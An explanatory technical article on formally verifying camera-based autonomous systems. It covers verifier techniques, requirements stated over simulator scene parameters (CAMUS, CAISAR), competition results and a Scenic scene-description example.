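# Formal verification of autonomous systems using simulator structure and scene description

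## The autonomous system, the simulator and the verifier

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers have long applied it to hardware and software designs. An autonomous system, such as a car that brakes by itself or an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, is a machine that chooses its own actions based on what its sensors measure. Many of these systems use a camera and a neural network, which is a function whose numerical settings come from training on examples. The network uses the camera image to estimate a quantity such as the distance to an obstacle.

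Developers mostly check such systems by running them on real roads and in simulators, which are programs that imitate both the world and the camera. *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need about 8.8 billion miles of driving to show that it matches the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Simulated miles cost less, but any finite number of runs leaves untried scenes between the tried ones. Verification with simulator structure aims to cover those gaps by treating the simulator as a function from a scene description to an image, so that one can prove statements about it.

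### A car that brakes by itself

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a benchmark small enough to follow by hand. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop short of it. The car's state is its distance d from the obstacle in metres and its speed v in metres per second. Twenty times a second, a front camera takes a picture of 32 by 32 pixels (the pictures come from CARLA, a driving simulator). A perception network estimates the distance from the picture. A controller, which is a small neural network, combines that estimate with the car's true speed and outputs a braking command u between 0 and 1. The car then slows at 2.53 + 5.40u metres per second squared for a twentieth of a second, until the camera takes the next picture, in which the obstacle looks slightly bigger.

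In symbols, let s stand for the scene parameters, the numbers and choices that fix one scene. Here they include d and v, and also things like lighting and weather. Then

x = g(s),  u = c(p(x)),  s′ = F(s, u).

The renderer g turns the scene parameters into an image x, and the perception network p turns the image into an estimate. The controller c turns the estimate into a command (in this benchmark c also receives v), and the dynamics F give the scene one step later. Composing these steps gives s′ = F(s, c(p(g(s)))). This repeating cycle is the closed loop. An error in p matters because it changes later images. For example, a car that brakes too late gets a closer view at the next step.

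Suppose the car is 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s. A command of 0.5 produces a deceleration of 5.23 m/s², so after one turn of the loop, which lasts 0.05 seconds, the speed is about 9.74 m/s and the distance 29.5 m. Full braking produces 7.93 m/s², and at that rate a car moving at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop. A car that starts at 30 m/s and 20 m from the obstacle will therefore hit it whatever the networks do. A requirement that includes such starts is false, and a verifier ought to refute it.

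### Inside the simulator

A simulator has three parts. The first, scene set-up, takes values for the scene parameters and assembles a three-dimensional scene with positioned shapes, surface materials, lights, and a camera with a position and a lens. The physics engine, which plays the role of F, takes the current state of the objects, a command and a time step, and returns the next state. For the braking car, F is two lines of arithmetic, but an engine for a walking robot has to compute contact forces and friction.

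The renderer takes the assembled scene and returns a grid of pixel values. According to *A Survey* (2025), a review of robotics simulators, it processes the geometry, applies textures, calculates the light arriving from each source, and runs shading models that determine the final appearance of each surface. Some renderers project surfaces onto the pixel grid, while ray tracers follow paths of light through the scene and reproduce shadows and reflections more accurately. In a proof, g includes the set-up step, so it maps scene parameters directly to the image.

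Rendering combines arithmetic with a very large number of either/or decisions. At each pixel the renderer determines which surface is nearest to the camera, and moving the obstacle by a centimetre can switch a pixel from grey road to red bumper. These switches cause much of the difficulty in analysing a renderer.

### What a verifier takes in and gives back

A verifier is a program that takes a function, a set of inputs and a property. *Fast and Complete* (2020) states the usual problem for a neural network f, which is to prove or disprove that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a set C. Most requirements can be rewritten in this form. For example, "the estimate is within 5 m of the truth" becomes "5 minus the size of the error is at least 0". The verifier returns "proved", "refuted" (with a counterexample, an input that breaks the property) or "unknown".

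A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false in the model under analysis. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always returns a verdict of proved or refuted. Safety arguments require soundness. Completeness is computationally demanding because finding the exact minimum of f over C is NP-complete in general, so no known method runs in polynomial time in the worst case.

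Most practical verifiers save time by over-approximation, which means computing a larger set that contains the exact set of outputs. If the larger set contains no bad outputs, neither does the exact one, and the proof holds. If it does contain a bad output, that output may not be in the exact set, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

A case that a verifier leaves unknown may still be safe, as the braking benchmark shows. The benchmark divides the starting states, up to 60 m and 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells and replaces the camera with a surrogate, a trained network that produces images from states. An earlier verifier by Cai, Fan and Bak proved 2,669 cells safe, found failures in 3,463 and left 3,868 unknown. Akinwande and colleagues later settled all the unknown cells and found that 3,867 were safe and one contained a failure.

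Soundness guarantees also have limits, because they apply to a model and computers round their numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) cites earlier work that exploited numerical errors in the solver inside one class of verifiers, and notes that sound verifiers that instead propagate bounds do not have this weakness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, mentions that a network verified over the real numbers may still misbehave when it runs in finite precision.

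### Exact encoding, on one unit

Verifiers work best on networks built from weighted sums and one simple non-linear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), r = max(0, y). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A single ReLU is enough to show both main techniques.

Suppose the car's distance estimate can be up to 2 m too short or 4 m too long, so the error y lies between −2 and 4. The property to prove is that the size of the error, |y|, never exceeds 5 m. A network can compute |y| as 2r − y, using a single ReLU r = max(0, y). For y = 4 this gives 8 − 4 = 4, and for y = −2 it gives 0 + 2 = 2. The true range of |y| is 0 to 4, so the property holds.

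The exact method, following Albarghouthi, encodes the unit as logic: if y > 0 then r = y, and if y ≤ 0 then r = 0. The verifier adds the input range, −2 ≤ y ≤ 4, and the negation of the property, 2r − y > 5. It then passes these constraints to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for numbers that satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic statements. In the first case 2r − y equals y, so y would have to exceed 5. In the second it equals −y, so y would have to be below −5. Both are outside the input range, so no solution exists and the property is proved. If the property had set the limit at 3 m, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as y = 3.5.

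Mixed-integer linear programming, MILP for short, reaches the same answer by optimisation. It allows only linear inequalities, plus some variables that must be whole numbers. A variable b that is either 0 or 1 records whether the unit is off or on:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ y,  r ≤ 4b,  r ≤ y + 2(1 − b).

These constraints force r = y when b = 1 and r = 0 when b = 0. The constants 4 and 2 come from the limits on y. For general limits l < 0 < u, they become u and −l, so the encoding can't be written without bounds on y. Maximising 2r − y under the constraints gives 4, which is below 5.

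Verification is hard because each unit has two cases, so n units can produce 2ⁿ combinations. Without these case splits, the problem could be solved in polynomial time. *When to Trust AI* (2023) notes that Reluplex, an early SMT solver designed for neural networks, takes exponential time in the worst case and cannot scale to large networks. Verifiers therefore begin by looking for units whose input is always positive or always negative over the whole input set. Such a unit reduces to r = y or r = 0, respectively, and no longer needs the variable b.

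### Bound propagation, on the same unit

The other technique, bound propagation, computes guaranteed lower and upper limits through the network one operation at a time, without enumerating cases. With plain intervals, y in [−2, 4] gives r in [0, 4]. Then 2r lies in [0, 8], −y lies in [−4, 2], and their sum lies in [−4, 10]. The upper limit of 10 exceeds 5, so the verdict is unknown, although the true maximum is 4.

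The figure of 10 is loose because interval arithmetic treats r and y as unrelated once it has computed their ranges, so it combines r = 4 with y = −2, which never occur together. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that computes x − x. The answer is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

Linear bounds keep the relation. Instead of limiting r by constants, they trap it between two straight lines in y. The upper line joins the ReLU's two end points, (−2, 0) and (4, 4), which gives r ≤ ⅔(y + 2). Substituting,

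2r − y ≤ 4/3 · (y + 2) − y = y/3 + 8/3,

and at y = 4 this reaches 4. The bound is exact and the property is proved, with no case split at all. From below, any line r ≥ αy with α between 0 and 1 stays under the ReLU, so 2r − y ≥ (2α − 1)y. Choosing α = 0 gives a lower limit of −4, α = 1 gives −2, and α = ½ gives 0, which is again exact. The slope is a free choice, every choice is sound, and some are much better than others. Some of the best-known tools, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains, search for good slopes by gradient descent.

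Relaxing the whole-number condition on b turns the exact mixed-integer encoding into an over-approximation. If b may take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities leave exactly the triangle under that upper line and above both r = 0 and r = y. A proof on the relaxed version also holds for the exact one. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses this to restore exactness for a few units at a time. Branch and bound, which *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes as the basis of many leading verifiers, splits an undecided unit into the cases y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 and bounds each separately. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

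With more layers even good linear bounds drift from the truth. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each:

| Method | Lower limit of the output | Upper limit of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (mixed-integer) | −33 | about 18.9 |
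| Linear bounds | −42 | 24.3 |
| Intervals | −56 | 32 |

Linear bounds, unlike intervals, would prove that this output stays above −45. They would not prove that it stays above −40, so for that limit the verifier has to split cases or compute the exact answer. Bound propagation has still been the better tradeoff in practice. Tools based on it have won every recent edition of the field's annual competition.

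### Following the car over time

All of that concerns a single pass through a network, but the braking requirement covers a whole run. Checking it relies on the reachable set, which contains all the states the car can be in after a given time, from a given set of starting states. If no reachable set touches the forbidden region (here, contact with the obstacle), no run ends in a crash.

A box of states might cover distances from 29 to 31 m and speeds from 9 to 11 m/s. If bound propagation shows that the command lies between 0.4 and 0.6 for every image from that box, the deceleration lies between 4.69 and 5.77. One step later, the speed lies between about 8.71 and 10.77 m/s and the distance between 28.45 and 30.55 m. The distance range has grown from 2 m to 2.1 m. Part of that growth is real, since cars at different speeds move apart. But the new box also includes states that would arise only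 if a car close to the obstacle braked as gently as a distant one, which the real controller might never do. Each step starts from the whole of the previous step's box, including any states the real system cannot reach, so the overestimate can accumulate over the benchmark's 238 steps.

Akinwande and colleagues counter this by bounding several steps at once and by working backwards from the crash to compute the states from which it is possible. They also deliberately fix the horizon, at 238 steps or 11.9 seconds. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues proved in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (2021) that without a time limit, questions about which states such systems can reach are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them. With a limit, the questions become decidable but are still very hard.

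### The missing formula for the camera

The worked step above assumed that the range of commands "for every image from that box" was known. Computing that range requires g. The verifier already has the other three functions, since the weights of p and c are in a file and F is a short formula. But for a real camera, nobody has a formula for g, which gives the image from the state of the world.

Hsieh gives several reasons. Lighting, road texture, temperature and many other factors affect the image, and no one can list them all. The space of images is also enormous: a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, can take roughly 10 to the power 362,000 different values. The task is also hard to define, because "this image shows a lane" has no mathematical meaning that covers every kind of paint and weather. Engineers do have an executable model, a simulator that produces an image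 on request.

One response is to treat the camera as a black box. Hsieh groups the camera and network into one component whose task is easy to state (report the car's true position), proves the rest of the system safe under an assumption about that component's errors, and tests the assumption by sampling. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) likewise treats sensing and perception as a black box and the controller and dynamics as known. This is workable, but the guarantee becomes statistical for the component most likely to fail.

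A simulator's renderer permits more because it is a program with a written definition. It can also produce only a small fraction of all possible images. In the braking scene, a handful of numbers determine all 1,024 pixels of a 32 by 32 grey frame. A proof can therefore range over those numbers and use g to map them to pixels, which is the idea behind the CAMUS formulation of perception requirements. How much a verifier can do with g depends on how much of the simulator it can access.

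| Access to the simulator | What a verifier gains |
|---|---|
| Run it only | It can find failures, but it cannot rule them out. |
| See the parameters and their ranges | It has a definite set of scenes to make statements about, and can divide that set into cells. |
| Obtain derivatives | It can follow the direction in which a scene gets worse and, given a guaranteed limit on the rate of change, extend each test result to nearby scenes. |
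| Read the operations | It can carry bounds through the renderer or encode it as constraints, and so prove a property for every scene in the set. |

The first level is black-box use. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note that proving the absence of failures with black-box methods may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples. They add that people still use these methods because they work on almost any system and are often the only feasible option for large ones.

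A guarantee about untested scenes requires a bound on the derivative that holds everywhere, because the derivative at one scene guarantees nothing about the next. Suppose the distance estimate could be shown never to change by more than 1.5 m for each metre of true distance. With tests every half metre, every distance would be within 0.25 m of a tested one, so the estimate there could differ from the tested value by at most 0.375 m. Few simulators offer even the raw derivatives. Of the ten that *A Survey* compares, three support differentiable physics, which provides derivatives of physical states such as positions rather than of pixels.

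At the fourth level, the braking car's missing step can be computed. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) derives linear bounds on every pixel for a given range of object movements in a scene, then carries those bounds through the controller and the dynamics to the reachable states. Access alone does not guarantee that such a computation is feasible. Corso and colleagues observe that a network with millions of weights may be fully open to inspection but still too large to analyse, so its owners test it as a black box. The same can happen with a renderer that has public source code but traces millions of light paths for each frame.

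## State the requirement over scenes instead of pixels

Before a verifier can use the renderer, someone has to specify what the perception network must achieve. A verifier that has only the network p can check conditions on pixel values and p's outputs, but obstacles and pedestrians aren't defined in those terms. Most work on image networks avoids this difficulty by proving a property that doesn't require a description of what the image shows.

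### Robustness around one image

That property is local robustness. Take a classifier f, one image x and a small number ε. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write it as

for all x′:  ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε  ⇒  f(x′) = f(x).

Here ‖x − x′‖ measures how far apart two images are, usually by the largest change in any single pixel. The formula then requires the network to give the same answer for every image in a box around x, where each pixel may rise or fall by up to ε. Researchers took it up because of adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Alberti and colleagues add that it is often impossible to specify the network's task for inputs such as photographs, but easy to define a box around a given photograph.

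For the braking car, a proof of this kind might take one picture from 30 m away and show that the distance estimate barely changes when each pixel changes by at most one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. It would guarantee nothing at 29.9 m, because when the obstacle moves slightly, a single edge pixel switching from road to bumper is enough to put the picture outside the box. Most images inside the box are the original plus faint noise that no change in the scene would produce. The formula also compares f only with itself, so a network that gives the same wrong answer across the whole box passes.

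In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) define a global version of robustness, which requires any two images within ε of each other to receive the same class, instead of only those around one sample. They call it intractable to verify. It is also unsuitable as a requirement over the full space of pixel arrays. Any picture there can be turned into any other through a series of steps smaller than ε, so a classifier that met the requirement would have to give every picture the same label.

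### Inputs that already have a meaning

Requirements with more content are possible when the inputs are physical quantities. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in a version that consists of 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft, among them the distance and the two speeds, and returns five scores, one for each possible advice to the pilot. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Alberti and colleagues write the first of its ten properties in physical units:

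distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft,  own speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s,  intruder's speed ≤ 60 ft/s  ⇒  score of "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500.

If the other aircraft is more than 17 km away and much slower, the score for "no action needed" has to stay low. This requirement covers every such encounter, and an aviation engineer can judge whether it is the right one.

Even in this case the verifier checks something slightly different. The networks work on normalised numbers, and a raw output o corresponds to a score of about 373.95·o + 7.52. The limit of 1,500 therefore becomes o ≤ 3.991, and the verifier's input file contains only that figure. Alberti and colleagues call this difference between the requirement an expert writes and the one a tool checks the "embedding gap". If the conversion is wrong, the tool will produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

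ACAS Xu's larger limitation is that it bypasses perception, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out. The aircraft gets the intruder's position from its sensors and from communication with the ground, so no network has to find the intruder in an image.

### What current tools can settle

In the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 24 regular benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, proving 1,982 properties and refuting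 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers had built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108.

ACAS Xu shows how much the tools have improved. Its ten properties give 186 instances, which originally took from seconds to days each, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of under two minutes per instance.

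Images remain harder. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best of these reaches 84% accuracy, and the verifier can prove that it classifies 66% of test images correctly even when each pixel may change by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. A network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 steps has 57% accuracy and a proof for only 35% of images. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the benchmark's 60 instances, which the proposer chose partly for their difficulty.

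The competition also has an instance type that resembles "the pedestrian is detected". It uses a reduced version of YOLO, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them. The property requires that, for any bounded change to the pixels of a given image, at least one box still reports the same object. This is local robustness again, because it covers only small changes to a picture whose content is already known. A proof of it does not show that the detector will find a different pedestrian on another street.

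### Why the requirement does not fit into pixels

Girard-Satabin and colleagues start from the requirement a regulator would want. For any image that contains pedestrians, whatever the weather or the camera angle, the system detects and avoids all of them. Written over images, it comes out as

for all x in ?,  Φ?(f(x)),

where Φ stands for the property and the question marks for the two things that nobody can fill in.

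The first is the set of images. As with Hsieh's example of a lane, there is no exact definition of the pixel arrays that show a street with people in it, and a handwritten one would be incomplete. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a partly automated car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination that is hard to anticipate.

The second is the property itself. To check that the network found every pedestrian in x, the formula must refer to where the pedestrians are, but x contains only brightness values. A formula that could extract the positions from x without error would already be a perfect pedestrian detector. Testers avoid this circularity by having people label pictures, but people can label only finitely many, and a proof must also cover the unlabeled ones.

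### Putting the renderer inside the formula

A simulator runs in the opposite direction. It starts from a list of pedestrians and produces the picture, so the truth about the picture is available before the picture exists. CAMUS, short for Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators, uses this by quantifying over scene parameters:

for all s in S,  Φ(s, p(g(s))).

S is the set of scenes the simulator accepts, and Φ compares the network's output with the scene s. This fills both gaps. The simulator's parameter ranges define the input set, and Φ can refer to the pedestrians because s lists them. "Pedestrian" means whatever g draws when s contains one, so the guarantee covers only what the simulator can draw. The paper calls for simulator images that are realistic and varied enough for the network to generalise.

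For a pedestrian detector, Φ could require that, for every pedestrian position in s, the network's output contains a position within half a metre of it. Writing the requirement formally makes it easier to notice that no network can meet it when a scene places a pedestrian directly behind a truck, where the camera cannot see them. The engineer therefore has to restrict Φ to pedestrians with some minimum number of visible pixels. The simulator can count these pixels because it records which surface it drew at each one.

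### A camera with two pixels

A very small example shows what the renderer adds to a proof. A bright bar slides across a camera that has only two pixels. The single scene parameter s, between 0 and 1, gives the bar's position, and

g(s) = (s, 1 − s).

As the bar leaves one pixel, it enters the other. An alarm network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). The bar is always in view, so the requirement is that its output is always positive.

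If the verifier's only constraint is that each pixel lies between 0 and 1, it finds the pair (0, 0), for which the alarm is ReLU(−0.5) = 0, and refutes the requirement. The counterexample is correct for the network alone, but no scene produces two dark pixels. In every scene, x₁ + x₂ = s + (1 − s) = 1, so the alarm is 0.5 and the requirement holds.

Even with g, a verifier that computes a separate interval for each pixel gets x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1] from s in [0, 1], which is the full square again, including (0, 0). It can get tighter bounds by cutting [0, 1] into k equal pieces and computing the intervals for each piece separately. On the piece from i/k to (i + 1)/k, the first pixel is at least i/k and the second is at least 1 − (i + 1)/k, so their sum is at least 1 − 1/k for every i.

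| Pieces k | Sum is at least | Alarm is at least | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | unknown |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | proved |
| 10 | 9/10 | 2/5 | proved |

Two pieces just fail, because the guaranteed alarm is exactly zero, and three suffice. Linear bounds would need only one piece, because they keep x₁ = s and x₂ = 1 − s as expressions in s, and s cancels in the sum. Cutting takes little computation here because there is only one parameter. With ten parameters and three pieces for each, the verifier would have to check 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells.

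The three-piece proof also shows how local robustness relates to a requirement over scenes. In the middle piece, both pixels lie between 1/3 and 2/3, which is the robustness box with ε = 1/6 around the image of s = 1/2. The other two pieces are boxes of the same size around the images of s = 1/6 and s = 5/6. The three local proofs therefore add up to a global one, provided the three boxes contain every image the camera can produce, and proving that they do requires g.

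Verifiers already receive boxes of this kind. Ladner and colleagues describe the MetaRoom benchmark, in which a simulated camera moves through a scanned room by distances such as 0.01 mm. The specification gives each pixel's lowest and highest value during the movement. Later work bounds such images over wider ranges of camera motion.

### Perception and control as separate proofs

The formula so far applies to any output, including a steering command. CAMUS recommends verifying two parts of the system separately. The perception part p recovers facts about the scene from the image, and the reasoning part, which corresponds to the controller c, uses those facts to choose an action. The property for p requires that it capture what matters about s, and the property for c requires that it follow the driving rules.

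The strictest form of the perception property is exact recovery:

for all s in S,  p(g(s)) = s.

The network has to undo the renderer and return every number that went into the scene. This fails as soon as two different scenes produce the same image, since p can return only one answer for it. Against a plain background, an obstacle 1.5 m wide at 20 m can look just like one 3 m wide at 40 m. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore relax the property to a tolerance ε:

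for all s in S,  ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

This ε limits the error in the recovered scene, in metres or degrees, whereas the ε of local robustness limits a change in pixels. According to the paper, g no longer has to give each scene its own image. But if s₁ and s₂ produce the same image, the network's single answer must lie within ε of both, so the two scenes can be at most 2ε apart. With a tolerance of 5 m, the obstacles at 20 m and 40 m make the requirement unachievable, because any distance the network returns is at least 10 m wrong for one of them. Retraining cannot fix this, so the engineer has to narrow S, for instance by fixing the obstacle's width, or give the system a second sensor. The relaxed property is achievable where the geometry is simple enough, as a certified pose estimator in later work demonstrates.

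Nor does p have to return everything. Image noise and decorative detail are of no use to a controller, and some parameters, such as the braking car's speed, leave no trace in a still picture. The requirement for that car could be

for all s in S,  |d − p(g(s))| ≤ 5 m,

where d is the true distance in s. Lighting and weather have disappeared from the network's output but remain under "for all s", so the estimate has to be good in all of them. The same device lets one network face several simulators. Their parameter lists differ, but each contains the few quantities that matter, and a simple mapping from each list extracts them.

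Once the tolerance is proved, the controller can be verified without analyzing images. Suppose the 5 m limit holds and the car approaches from far away at no more than 10 m/s. Suppose also that the controller brakes fully from the first image for which the estimate is below 12 m, and keeps braking. The estimate for the previous image was at least 12 m, so the true distance was then at least 7 m. The car has covered at most 0.5 m since, so it has at least 6.5 m left when it begins to brake. Full braking, at 7.93 m/s², stops it within 6.3 m. A different controller, or a different country's traffic rules, would need a new short proof like this one but could reuse the more demanding proof about p.

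### The experiment behind CAMUS

The 2019 preprint described an experiment but left the results for later. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues reported them in *CAMUS*, the version published at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. The images are black-and-white squares of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 pixels. A white pixel is an obstacle, and the bottom half of the image is the danger zone. A network with two hidden layers, of about 24 and 12 units for the largest images, has to output "change direction" if the danger zone contains any obstacle and "no change" otherwise.

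The authors wrote ONNX2SMT to translate such networks for a solver. It reads ONNX, a file format that most machine-learning software can export, and writes SMT-LIB, the common input language of SMT solvers. It handles the usual operations, such as weighted sums, convolutions and max pooling. Each weight becomes an exact fraction (one is −5585077/33554432), so the solver works with real numbers and avoids the rounding that occurs when the program runs. The user then adds the scene constraints and the negated property by hand below the generated code, and the solver searches for a counterexample.

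| Image size | Images the simulator can produce | Time for z3 | Time for CVC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s |
| 5 × 5 | 2,672 | 30.2 s | 61.2 s |
| 7 × 7 | 19,650 | 434 s | over an hour |

The solver z3 proved that the network never misses an obstacle at all three image sizes. Two other solvers, Yices and COLIBRI, settled none of the cases. For the largest images, the network was trained on 500 examples, so the proof extends well beyond the training data.

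The authors pose two properties, no missed obstacles and no false alarms, but the reported proofs concern only the first. A network that always outputs "change direction" would also satisfy it. Brute force could check all 19,650 images in well under a second because the network is so small, whereas z3 took seven minutes. But that figure counts only the 7 by 7 images with at most three white pixels. The constraint the authors describe lets every pixel be black or white independently, which allows about 560 trillion images. If the solver used that constraint, the proof covers far more images than the simulator can draw, and brute force could not have replaced it.

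The CAMUS experiment did not translate the simulator g, a short Python script that placed white pixels. It used handwritten constraints instead, which require that each input is 0 or 1 and that at least one input in the danger zone is 1. This works because an obstacle in this world is a white pixel, so the requirement can be stated over pixels. CAMUS acknowledges that splitting perception from reasoning is unnecessary here for the same reason. The experiment therefore tested the translation of the network and the strength of the solvers, but not the central step of including a renderer in the formula. CAMUS leaves encoding g and S to future work, and suggests using a scene description language together with a modelling language for simulators. Scenic is one such scene description language.

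### From CAMUS to CAISAR

The group's later work focused on the network's side of the formula. CEA List (2020), the French institute where two of the authors worked, announced that a full-scale system would be the next stage. The project's web page, *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, lists the same three image sizes and describes larger ones as in progress. Girard-Satabin's doctoral thesis, *Verification and validation of Machine Learning techniques*, defended at the French laboratory LRI in November 2021, identifies three obstacles to verifying neural networks: missing specifications of the inputs, the explosion of ReLU cases, and the lack of a common representation for tools. The thesis addresses the first with CAMUS and the second with an algorithm from *DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) that divides the input space into regions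 where the network is linear and checks them separately.

The third led to CAISAR, a platform introduced by Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022). Its users write a requirement once, in a general specification language, and the platform translates it for several verifiers. This is relevant to CAMUS because p(g(s)) applies one function to the output of another, which the competition's specification format, VNN-LIB, could not express. The first version of VNN-LIB allowed only limits on the inputs of a single network and linear comparisons of its outputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) also fault the format for lacking a precise syntax and meaning. CAISAR gets round the restriction by merging everything into one network. If a requirement applies one network to the output of another, or does arithmetic on the inputs, the platform adds those steps to the network file as extra operations,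 so an ordinary verifier can read the result. It closes the embedding gap for ACAS Xu in the same way, by building the normalisation into the network so that the engineer can write a value such as 1,500 directly instead of its normalised equivalent.

In 2026 the competition adopted VNN-LIB 2.0, which allows several networks and non-linear arithmetic in one specification. This standard format can therefore express a requirement of the CAMUS form, as long as someone supplies g as a network or a formula. Alberti and colleagues' published examples include aircraft networks, a digit classifier and pairs of networks, but no renderer.

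### The cost of a larger formula

An obvious objection to CAMUS is that adding a renderer in front of p makes a hard problem harder. CAISAR's own measurements show that even small additions can make verification harder. PyRAT, one of the stronger verifiers, proved six of ten ACAS Xu properties in their original form. With normalisation included, which adds a subtraction and a division for each input and the reverse for the output, it proved two and ran out of time on the rest. Some of that loss comes from the way CAISAR splits the input into single numbers, which verifiers handle poorly. With two networks chained together, PyRAT and a second tool, nnenum, reached no verdict within an hour, and a third reported that the property was false. A renderer would add far more operations than normalisation does.

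But difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary, not just on the number of operations. With g included, only the scene parameters vary, and a verifier can split a handful of ranges into smaller pieces, which it could never do with a separate range for each of 1,024 pixels. One of the 2026 benchmarks is set up this way. A trained image generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a car ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million weights but only five inputs, and the two best tools settled 20 of the 21 instances, eight of them with a proof. The result is only somewhat encouraging, because the input ranges were small and a trained generator is much easier for these tools to handle than a ray tracer.

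Girard-Satabin and colleagues concede that their formulation may make the problem more complex, but they argue that safety engineering has accepted such restrictions before. Programmers of critical software bound their loops, release all the memory they allocate and avoid function references, giving up some freedom of expression to make their programs safer. Developers of a self-driving car would similarly give up end-to-end training, in which a single network learns to turn images directly into commands. The researchers describe that approach as often much more efficient than designing perception and control separately.

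## Write the scene description

CAMUS calls for a proof over every scene s in a set S, so S has to be written down. This is done with a scene description, a program or file that specifies which scenes are possible and, in some languages, how likely each one is. Most scene description languages come from testing, where engineers wanted many varied simulator runs without placing every car by hand. Verification requires more from the language than testing does, because a verifier needs the whole set in a form it can compute with, not just one valid scene at a time.

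### What the description has to contain

Nine kinds of information matter in a scene description, and most correspond to a symbol in the requirement "for all s in S, Φ(s, p(g(s)))" or in the closed loop.

| The language must express | Driving example | Use in a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Objects with typed parameters and ranges | A parked van is 1.9 to 2.1 m wide and up to 60 m away | Gives S its dimensions |
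| Spatial relations | A pedestrian stands half a metre behind the van | Ties parameters together |
| Hard constraints | No scene starts too close for full braking to help | Removes scenes from S |
| Probabilities | One scene in four has rain | Supports "fails in under 1% of scenes", but "never fails" does not need it |
| Behaviour and reactions | The pedestrian steps out when the tested car is within 15 m | Supplies part of F |
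| Sensor position and optics | The camera sits 2.4 m up and sees an angle of 90° | Input to g |
| Appearance | The sun is 30 to 35° above the horizon and the road is wet | Input to g |
| The requirement | The distance estimate is within 5 m of the truth | Supplies Φ |
| The link from each parameter to the image | The sun's angle sets the light direction in the road's shading formula | Defines g |

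The last row is the easiest to overlook. A simulator can accept a description containing the words "moderate rain", but a verifier cannot use them until someone identifies the renderer operations that read the value.

### A short program in Scenic

The best-developed academic language of this kind is Scenic. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe it in full in *Scenic*. It is a probabilistic programming language, in which a variable can hold a random choice instead of a fixed value. The program below puts the braking car from the first section behind a second car that starts from rest, pulls away, and brakes hard whenever the tested car gets close.

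```
param map = localPath('town.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model
param weather = Discrete({'CLEAR': 3, 'RAIN': 1})

behavior PullAway(trigger):
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < trigger:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)

v = Range(0, 30)
gap = Range(0, 60)

ego = new Car with speed v
other = new Car ahead of ego by gap,
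    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior PullAway(Range(5, 15))

require v * v / 15.86 < gap
require[0.5] gap < 20
```

The first two lines load a road map and a library of driving terms such as `Car` and `roadDirection`. By convention, `ego` is the tested car. It has no behaviour here because the system under test is supposed to drive it. `Range` picks a number uniformly from an interval. `Discrete` picks from a weighted list, whose weights here make clear weather three times as likely as rain.

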